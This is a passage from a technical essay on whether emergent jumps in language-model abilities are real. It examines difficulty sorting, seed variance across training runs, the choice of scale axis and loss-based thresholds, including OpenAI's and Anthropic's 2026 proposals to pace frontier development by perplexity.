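2. For each question and each model below that threshold, they took the right option's share p of the probability of all the options, and calculated −(1 − p)². This is a version of the Brier score that ignores how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.
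3. They averaged the result over those models to get a difficulty score for each question.
4. They sorted the questions by this score and divided them into ten equal groups, or three for forecasting.

On the easiest questions, performance rose with compute, fell, and then rose again, with the second rise starting near the threshold. On the hardest questions, it fell and then rose. The two trends roughly canceled out below the threshold, and performance rose on both groups above it.

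For the hard questions, Wu and Lo adopt the idea of a distractor task. Their example asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average of 18 percent to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "doesn't". But they also gave 29 percent to "cold to hot ever", and overlooking the negation doesn't explain that. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows.

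A simpler possibility is that the sorting itself produced the opposite trends, since Wu and Lo used the same models to sort the questions and to draw the curves below the threshold. Suppose no model below the threshold knows anything about a set of two-option questions. The small and large ones give each option a probability of 0.5, while a medium-sized one picks an option at random on each question and gives it 0.8. The questions it happens to get right will count as easy. As model size increases, the probability of the right option goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back on the "easy" questions and from 0.5 to 0.2 and back on the "hard" ones, while the average over all the questions stays at about 0.5.

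Wu and Lo print twelve example questions with the answers of three Pythia models, and the results fit this account. The middle model, with 160 million parameters, was the most confident, giving its top option an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 44 percent for the model with 70 million parameters and 33 percent for the one with 1 billion. On a question about what comes from cacao seeds, the models gave chocolate 37, 71 and 32 percent, from smallest to largest. However, Wu and Lo chose these questions to illustrate the pattern, so they are weak evidence about the whole test. Averaging over many models would also shrink the effect, unless the models shared biases, such as one toward the same answer letter. A direct check would be to sort the questions with one set of models and draw the curves with another.

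Other results in the paper limit the explanation. When Wu and Lo used the right option's probability without dividing by the total for all the options, the downward trends disappeared for arithmetic and Persian. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues likewise found that wrong options disturb the trend. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, scores on the hardest questions fell to near zero and stayed there, with no clear U-shape. The text of an appendix describes the opposite pattern for Hindu knowledge and combinations of concepts, with a U-shape on the easy questions. Wu and Lo acknowledge that their account may not fit every reported case of emergence.

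They also used the grouping to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using data from models below the threshold. They then extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted a steep rise, but an ordinary S-curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve gave a fairly good forecast but missed the acceleration.

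These forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance, because Wu and Lo chose the threshold after seeing where the rise began. They also chose polynomials of degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones to match the shapes they had observed. A degree-2 curve fitted to a fall that is leveling off has to turn upward eventually, whether or not the models' performance does. The forecasts were poor with degree 4 or 6 for the hard questions, or degree 7 for the easy ones.

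## Would the jump recur if the models were trained again?

For some skills, the jump might not recur, or it might appear at a different model size. If some runs at a given size learn a skill and others don't learn it at all, a plot with one run per size can show a jump that comes from which runs happened to learn it.

### Five sizes with one run each

Suppose we train one model at each of five increasing sizes and plot their scores on a skill. The models have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning the skill, from smallest to largest. A model that learns it scores close to 100 percent, and one that doesn't scores close to zero. The chance of learning it rises by 20 percentage points from each size to the next, so it doesn't jump at any particular size.

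The chance that the two smallest models fail and the three largest succeed is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 20 percent. The table gives the chance of each kind of plot.

| What the plot shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| One clean step, between sizes 1 and 2 | 8.5% |
| One clean step, between sizes 2 and 3 | 19.8% |
| One clean step, between sizes 3 and 4 | 19.8% |
| One clean step, between sizes 4 and 5 | 8.5% |
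| At least one larger model failing where a smaller one succeeded | 41.4% |
| Five successes or five failures | 1.9% |

57 percent of the plots show a single clean step from floor to ceiling. If two laboratories each trained such a series and both saw a clean step, the steps would be in the same place only 29 percent of the time. Averaging many runs at each size would instead give a straight line from 10 to 90 percent.

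### Hundreds of runs at every size

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real training runs, which they describe in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any they had trained on:

- In the addition task, models trained on problems of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. They wrote the answer backwards, starting with the last digit, and the problems included markers to help line up the digits. Each model size had 200 seeds.
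- In the counting task, models listed the numbers from a given start to a given end. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on 60. Each size had 250 seeds.

The researchers varied the models' depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of attention heads per layer). Attention heads are the units that carry information between tokens. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer problems and one with low accuracy. Such results are called bimodal.

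On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average score and the share of runs that scored above 20 percent rose more gradually. The most common result switches from failure to success even if the share of successful runs grows only from 40 to 60 percent. A plot with one run per size tends to follow the most common score, because a single run is more likely to come from the larger group.

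Zhao, Qin and colleagues also followed individual seed numbers across model sizes. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most sudden rise of the 250 and seed 205 gave the straightest line. But the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each of these curves is a series of independent draws, as in the five-size example.

On this account, the gap between two neighboring points can be real, because one model has learned the skill and the other hasn't. But it is a mistake to assume that any two models of those sizes would show the same gap. A claim that a skill "emerged at 13 billion parameters" could mean that most training runs at that size learn it, or only that one did.

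### A minimum size for success

One change in these experiments did look sudden. In the addition task, the smallest models all failed. When depth reached three layers or width reached two heads, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared, while other runs still scored near the bottom. The scores split into these two groups without first rising together.

To measure this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared the distribution of scores at each size with that at the largest size, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. The distance fell sharply where the successful cluster appeared, but changed only gradually where the most common score jumped. They interpret the sharp fall as marking the minimum capacity that the task requires. In the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect on sequences of the length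 they had trained on, but failed on longer ones at every width tested.

The evidence for a minimum size is good, but it can't establish a discontinuity. If all 200 runs at a size fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to test questions. Layers and heads also come in whole numbers, so nobody can train a model with, for example, 2.5 layers.

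The cluster of successful runs appeared at smaller sizes than the jump in the most common score, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed to succeed. Repeated small runs could also give earlier warning of a skill. If one run in ten succeeds at some size, 22 runs have a 90 percent chance of including at least one success.

### Do the clusters come from exact match?

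Exact-match scoring could create two clusters by itself. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, token errors are independent, and the error rates of different runs are spread evenly on a log scale between 100 percent and 0.01 percent. More than a quarter of the runs would still score below 5 percent on exact match, and more than a quarter would score above 95 percent, leaving less than half in between.

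Zhao, Qin and colleagues checked for this by averaging the highest single-token loss in each answer over the test. This measure has no cutoff, yet the runs on the addition task still formed clusters. The counting results were less clear. Even at the size where the clusters were most distinct, only a quarter of the runs failed, and their losses were widely spread.

They used the worst token because errors were rare, and an average over all tokens would have hidden them. This is reasonable for a task where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but it also emphasizes the difference between failed and successful runs. The result rules out a hard cutoff as the only cause of the clusters, though other continuous scores might not separate them equally well.

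### When an average falls although good runs improve

A changing share of failed runs can make the average score dip. In this invented example, failed runs score zero.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score of successful runs | Average score of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Medium | 40% | 85% | 34% |
| Large | 80% | 90% | 72% |

When Zhao, Qin and colleagues made four-layer models wider in the counting task, the average over all runs fell and then rose, because the medium-sized models failed more often. The average over runs that scored above 50 percent kept rising.

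The chance of success can also depend on the amount of training data, and more data doesn't always raise it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports that wider networks learned a synthetic problem more reliably in every setting tested. But in some settings, networks began to succeed as the dataset grew, failed with more data, and succeeded again with still more.

These experiments suggest another possible explanation for PaLM's dips on the inverse scaling tasks. Medium-sized models may have been more likely to fail, even if the scores of successful runs would have kept rising with model size.

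### Language models with a new final layer

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead started with two models that Alibaba had already pretrained, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output head (which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities). Then they trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question.

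With 80 random restarts of the smaller model at each mix, the results were:

- When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the training data, most runs scored near zero.
- At 10 percent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above.
- Above 20 percent, all the runs scored around chance or better.

The models near zero scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The gap between zero and 25 percent therefore reflects whether a run learned the format, and only the part above 25 percent reflects knowledge of the subjects. Such a plot could show a jump even if the models' knowledge didn't change.

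The larger model scored around chance or better in all 80 runs when MMLU made up 10 percent of the mix. This fits the idea that larger models succeed more reliably, but the larger model also went through its training data five times, while the smaller one did so only twice.

The clusters remained when performance was measured with a continuous loss. Some models that had looked alike, with accuracy near zero, fell into separate groups. The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. The runs were about equally good at predicting the training text but differed in how well they answered multiple-choice questions.

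### How the dip test detects clusters

People can easily see two peaks in a histogram that arose by chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore used the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, based on the distance between the data and the nearest distribution with one peak. It works as follows:

1. Sort the runs by score and plot the share of runs at or below each score. This gives a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1.
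2. Find the single-peaked distribution whose curve stays closest to the staircase. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The largest remaining vertical gap is the dip. It can't exceed 0.25, the value for runs split evenly between two exact scores.
3. Draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, where every score in a range is equally likely, and calculate their dips. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the one observed.

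The uniform distribution makes the test cautious because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance. The p-value was below 0.001 for the smaller Qwen model trained on 10 percent MMLU data when performance was measured by loss.

A significant result on the dip test means that the distribution has at least two peaks, according to the documentation for *dip.test* in the statistics program R. It doesn't show what caused the peaks or exactly how many there are. The test can also miss a small cluster. If 4 of 80 runs fail and the rest succeed, the dip is only about 0.025, less than a uniform sample of that size typically gives. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that every run behaves alike.

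### Two rules that fit the same examples

Zhao, Qin and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and forming it requires finding the sentence's main verb. A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which incorrectly gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

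Both rules gave the right answer to every question-formation example in training. Training also included copying statements, some of which had a nested structure that could push a model toward the grammatical rule. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different answers, so a model would score 100 percent if it always followed the grammatical rule and zero if it always followed the simpler one.

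When 90 percent of the copied statements had the nested structure, models with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy, meaning they applied the rules inconsistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. With one run at each depth, a researcher could have seen accuracy rise by 30 points or fall by 70. Even when all the copied statements were nested, some runs learned the simpler rule.

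This experiment suggests a reason runs form clusters. The training data may permit more than one solution, and the seed helps determine which one a model finds. The addition and counting tasks also tested models outside the range of their training, where two models that agree on the training data can behave very differently. Models may differ much less on tests that closely resemble the training data.

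This evidence is limited because the models trained from scratch were tiny and learned artificial tasks, and the Qwen runs shared almost all their starting weights, so they can't show how much separately pretrained models would differ. Separately pretrained models might vary more because they share no starting weights, or less because they have longer to recover from a bad start. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers some evidence from full pretraining on ordinary text. It found that some of the smaller Pythia models never learned a repetition task, while all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

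No one appears to have published a comparable study of a frontier model. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition lie close to a single power law, which would be a coincidence if each run's score had fallen at random into a high or a low cluster. This is weak evidence against bimodality here, because it rests on only three runs.

### How much ordinary benchmark scores vary

Repeated pretraining runs usually give similar scores on standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Scores were mostly consistent across runs on tests where the models beat chance. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, in which training loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. A plot that used one of these two runs would have understated what a model of that size usually achieves.

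Statistics calculated from the weights showed that these two runs had begun training abnormally long before their scores fell. But predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so this method could not have saved much computation. On several harder tests, every model scored at chance level throughout training, so the runs can't show whether a later jump on those tests would recur.

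Runs with similar scores can also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that, late in training, runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance agreement and identical answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across five runs at each of the same sizes. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike, but the smallest did not. Predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than they had been before training. A skill that depends on rare material may therefore vary more between runs than the average loss does.

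Some pretraining runs fail more broadly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of a small model that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

The largest models in this group of studies are from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table shows how much the scores varied between runs, in percentage points, and how much uncertainty came from the limited number of test questions.

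| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | 95% margin between runs | 95% margin from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
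| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is generally well below the uncertainty from test questions. But they compare one standard deviation between runs with a 95 percent margin for test questions, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The fifth column multiplies the standard deviation by 1.96 to make the two comparable. Variation between runs was then larger than the uncertainty from test questions on 5 of their 14 benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

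Newer studies also find that run-to-run variation matters mainly for small differences. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports accuracy swings of 2 to 4 percent for 1.3-billion-parameter models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage changed grammar test scores by −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Variation of this size could create a small bump on a scaling curve, but not a rise from 8 to 80 percent.

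However, most of these measurements come from tests on which the models were improving gradually or still guessing. Seeds might matter much more close to a jump. All ten 7-billion-parameter models were near chance on MMLU in its usual format, where the model picks a letter, but they scored 37 percent when Madaan and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. A separate 13-billion-parameter model jumped on the usual format after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the smaller models had seen. It was a single run, so the timing might have been different with another seed.

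In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores differed more between runs also tended to fluctuate more between the last checkpoints of a single run, so those checkpoints can help estimate ordinary noise without further training. They can't show a second cluster, though, because a run that failed to learn a skill may fail at all its final checkpoints.

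### Variation that comes from the test

Evaluating the same model again is much cheaper than training another, but it answers a different question. The table separates four sources of variation.

| Source | What to repeat | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The whole training run | Training recipe, questions, prompt and answer sampling |
| Test questions | The test, with new questions of the same kind | Trained model, prompt and answer sampling |
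| Prompt | The test, with new wording or worked examples | Trained model, questions and answer sampling |
| Answer sampling (decoding) | The same questions, with newly sampled answers | Trained model, questions and prompt |

Sampling new answers from the same model can change its score greatly on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluations of each of nine models. On the smaller tests, a change in one answer moved the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. The models were not retrained between evaluations, so none of this variation came from training.

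Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance on the same question.

Scores vary between tests because some questions are harder than others and each test contains a different selection. They also vary because of answer sampling, and changes to the prompt or the training seed can add to this second kind of variation. Training many models and giving them all the same test measures only the second kind. Wang points out that even perfectly repeatable scores can depend on which questions the test contains.

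A seed may also score high by luck on the particular test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines image classifiers that averaged 94.42 percent accuracy, with some runs above 95. When the test was split in half, the best network on one half was no better than average on the other, provided training had lasted long enough. Retesting on new questions can therefore help show whether the high score at the top of a suspected jump was luck.

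Seeds can matter more in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares runs that differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of some added weights. Their scores varied by about twice the 3.4-point margin expected from a test with 1,000 questions.

### How many runs to report

A success rate is only meaningful if the cutoff for success is fixed before anyone sees the results. Researchers should plot every run as its own point, including failed ones, and give the number of successes at each model size with a confidence interval. A histogram of the scores shows whether the cutoff separates two clusters or cuts through one. If the runs form one cluster, the average and spread describe them better than a success rate.

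*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) is an early example of this kind of reporting. It studies a network that learned arithmetic and similar procedures, and describes about 15 runs of each model on each of 13 tasks. It gives the fraction of seeds that passed 99 percent accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 70 percent at a larger size, then with one run at each, the larger model does better 49 percent of the time, the two get the same result 42 percent of the time, and the smaller one does better 9 percent of the time. The next table gives 95 percent Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples, for observed success rates of exactly 30 and 70 percent.

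| Runs at each size | Interval around 30% | Interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 40–89% |
| 20 | 15–52% | 48–85% |
| 30 | 17–48% | 52–83% |
| 50 | 19–44% | 56–81% |

The intervals still overlap slightly at 20 runs and separate by 30. Because observed rates also vary, researchers need about 25 to 30 runs at each size, depending on the test they use, for an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference at the 5 percent level. They need fewer if they already know that the rate at one size is either 30 or 70 percent. Choosing between those two rates by the majority of runs is correct 84 percent of the time with 5 runs and 95 percent with 15.

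Training the largest models even five times is usually too expensive. Developers can still retrain smaller models repeatedly, at sizes near the start of the rise. If a few of those runs succeed and many fail, a single run per size gives a misleading threshold.

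## Does the jump depend on measuring scale by parameters, compute or loss?

The jump often depends on how scale is measured. On the knowledge test MMLU, GPT-3 rose clearly above chance only at 175 billion parameters, while a later model family did so at 13 billion or fewer. Pretraining loss gives a more consistent threshold for models trained on the same text, but it leaves out much of what makes current models capable.

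### What each axis leaves out

| Horizontal axis | What two models at the same point share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Number of adjustable weights | Amount and quality of training text, training method |
| Training compute | Number of arithmetic operations | Split between model size and text, data quality, efficiency of the method |
| Pretraining loss | Average success at predicting a given text | Which parts of the text they predict well, any training after pretraining |

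DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla show that the position of a jump can depend on whether scale is measured by parameters or compute. Wei and colleagues report that smaller models in both families scored about as well as random guessing on MMLU, and that the largest ones did much better. The largest Gopher model has 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the largest Chinchilla model has only 70 billion parameters but trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's success therefore appears at a quarter of Gopher's size on a plot against parameters, but at almost the same place as Gopher's on a plot against compute.

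The choice of axis also affects how steep the rise looks. The Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters is 10 times the size of the one with 7 billion, but it took 66 times the compute to train because it also trained on more text. That is 3.3 doublings of parameters and 6 doublings of compute, so the same gain looks almost twice as steep per doubling of parameters as per doubling of compute.

Differences in training compute don't always explain why one model outperforms another. Du, Zeng and colleagues note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA-13B did better on MMLU than the largest GPT-3, which scored 43.9 percent according to the newsletter Understanding AI. LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, using roughly a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Du and colleagues attribute its better score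 to more training text and better filtering. The claim that MMLU ability emerges at 175 billion parameters was therefore specific to GPT-3's training recipe, and restating it in FLOPs would not have made it more general.

### More than 30 models on one curve

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and one architecture. The models differed mainly in size and in how much text they saw. There were two experiments:

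- Three long runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.
- 28 shorter runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, used 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Every run had its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids the problem with half-finished checkpoints described earlier.

The researchers gave the models 12 tests, six in English and six in Chinese, covering factual questions, common sense, reading, pronouns, exams and math word problems. When they plotted score against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve on each test. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

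Published results for four LLaMA sizes mostly showed the same pattern on six tasks. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at equal loss early in training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this, but they had no checkpoints to test.

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. No model from the 28 shorter runs scored above chance on them, including those with 6 billion parameters, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model did after much longer training. The threshold on MMLU and C-Eval also appeared under continuous scores.

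Models of different sizes could have followed separate curves instead of a single one. The chance of a right answer depends on the loss on that answer, while pretraining loss is an average over all the text. Du and colleagues found that some documents have much higher losses than others, so two models could have the same average loss but be good at predicting different text. Models of different sizes trained on the same corpus probably learn its contents in a similar order, which would keep the average informative about the loss on the answer.

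### From a loss threshold to a parameter threshold

Du and colleagues propose a new definition of emergence, in which an ability is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. To connect it with the 2022 definition, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

Here N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text. If the ability appears when the loss falls to η, setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that has it:

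N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Training on more text lowers L∞, which lowers N*. An invented example shows how far the threshold can move. Let η be 2.2, and let the loss be

L = 1.6 + (0.08/N)^(1/3) + (12.8/D)^(1/3),

with parameters N and tokens D both in billions. At 200 billion tokens the last term is 0.4, so L∞ is 2.0 and N* is 0.08 × 0.2^(−3), or 10 billion parameters. The table gives other combinations that reach a loss of exactly 2.2.

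| Training tokens | Smallest model with the ability | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 474 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.84 × 10²² |
| 1.6 trillion | 1.25 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 12.8 trillion | 0.64 billion | 4.9 × 10²² |

The parameter threshold varies about 16-fold and the compute threshold almost sixfold, while the loss threshold stays the same. A model trained on fewer than about 59 billion tokens would not gain the ability at any size.

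A loss axis can also distort a trend, by making steady gains seem to speed up as the loss approaches its floor. Suppose models with 1.25, 10, 80 and 640 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, have losses of 2.40, 2.20, 2.10 and 2.05, and some other score rises by 10 points with each eightfold increase in size. Plotted against parameters on a log axis, the scores lie on a straight line. Plotted against loss, they rise more and more steeply, because the first 10-point gain corresponds to a drop in loss of 0.20, the next to 0.10 and the last to 0.05.

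### A break at 2.2 or a gradual departure?

Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb, so their published results look like a bend rather than a discontinuity. Their formal definition permits either, since it only requires the score to be at chance when loss is above the threshold and to increase as loss falls below it. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, loss falls continuously with size, so a bend in the plot of score against loss also appears when score is plotted against parameter count.

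Even the bend could be the visible part of a smooth curve. Take the formula

accuracy = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 1.8))) percent,

which has no threshold anywhere.

| Loss | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.2% | 25.5% | 26.3% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 45.2% |

With MMLU's margin of about 0.7 points, the model at a loss of 2.2 could be distinguished from a guesser but the model at 2.3 could not, so a reader would place the threshold close to 2.2.

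Scores on four tests rose above chance at about the same loss, which is more striking. But the four results are not independent, because one of the mathematics tests is a translation of the other and the two exam collections resemble each other.

GSM8K scores may not have been flat before the threshold either. Du and colleagues report rank correlations between loss and score, where −1 means that a lower loss always went with a higher score. The correlation for MMLU is −0.80, as one would expect if scores only fluctuated during a long flat stretch. For GSM8K it is −0.975, almost the same as for RACE, a reading test whose scores rose from the start. GSM8K scores may have risen slowly while still near zero, or their flat stretch may have ended earlier than that of MMLU scores. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two exam collections, so exact-match scoring could also have hidden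 early progress in mathematics.

The multiple-choice format alone probably doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because RACE uses a similar format. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder, but they don't test this.

### When the validation text changes the ranking

Comparing models trained on different corpora requires a common validation text (text kept out of training), and the choice of text can change the result. Lourie and colleagues showed this with models from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Some were trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code.

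- On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a description, both groups fell on the same curve when the axis was loss on C4. When it was loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for their loss.
- On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed better against loss on C4, and models trained on C4 seemed better against loss on code.

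The likely reason is that training on code lowers the loss on code without helping equally on these tests. For example, two models might both score 60 percent. The first, trained on web pages, has a loss of 2.5 on web text and 1.5 on code. The second, trained on a mix that includes code, has losses of 2.6 and 1.2. The second model seems better when scores are plotted against web loss, because it reached the same score with a higher loss, but the first seems better when they are plotted against code loss. A plot that pools both kinds of model could show a jump where the points switch from one training corpus to the other.

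Lourie and colleagues also checked whether scores on the 46 tasks in the earlier study followed a simple curve,

score = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x is the validation loss. Only 18 tasks did. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

This count is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss score equally. MMLU scores could bend at the same loss in every model and still not fit the simple curve. The 28 tasks are a reason to doubt extrapolation, because a curve that fits weaker models well may not fit stronger ones.

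Small differences in setup also mattered. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one across a wider range of losses.

### Losses under different tokenizers

Losses per token are also hard to compare when models use different tokenizers, even on the same text, because the tokenizers may split it into different numbers of tokens. For example, one might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another into 200.

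| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Total loss on the passage | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the passage better, because each of its tokens covers more text. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. It doesn't correct for differences in training text, so researchers still need a validation text that suits all the models being compared. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the corpus and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. In another model family, a loss of 2.2 may correspond to a much weaker or stronger model.

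### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, treats loss as a guide to which abilities a model will have. It reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it for base models, on unseen code from its own codebase.

GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could reason productively step by step at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior to a specified standard.

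OpenAI matched these abilities to loss levels after the fact, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance where each would appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss, since many other things were improving at the same time. We can't separate these causes by looking at a single upgrade.

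Companies can compare losses when they cooperate. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's validation text with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 under the old one, and the apparent lack of progress since GPT-4 would be partly an artifact.

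### Anthropic's figures and what loss misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One reason is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results.

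The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
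| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss falls by only 0.002, so the jump is almost vertical on a loss axis. This happens because OpenAI gave o1 and o3 large amounts of reinforcement learning, and both models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect that training or the extra computation spent on each answer. OpenAI lists this limitation among the weaknesses of its metric.

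A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

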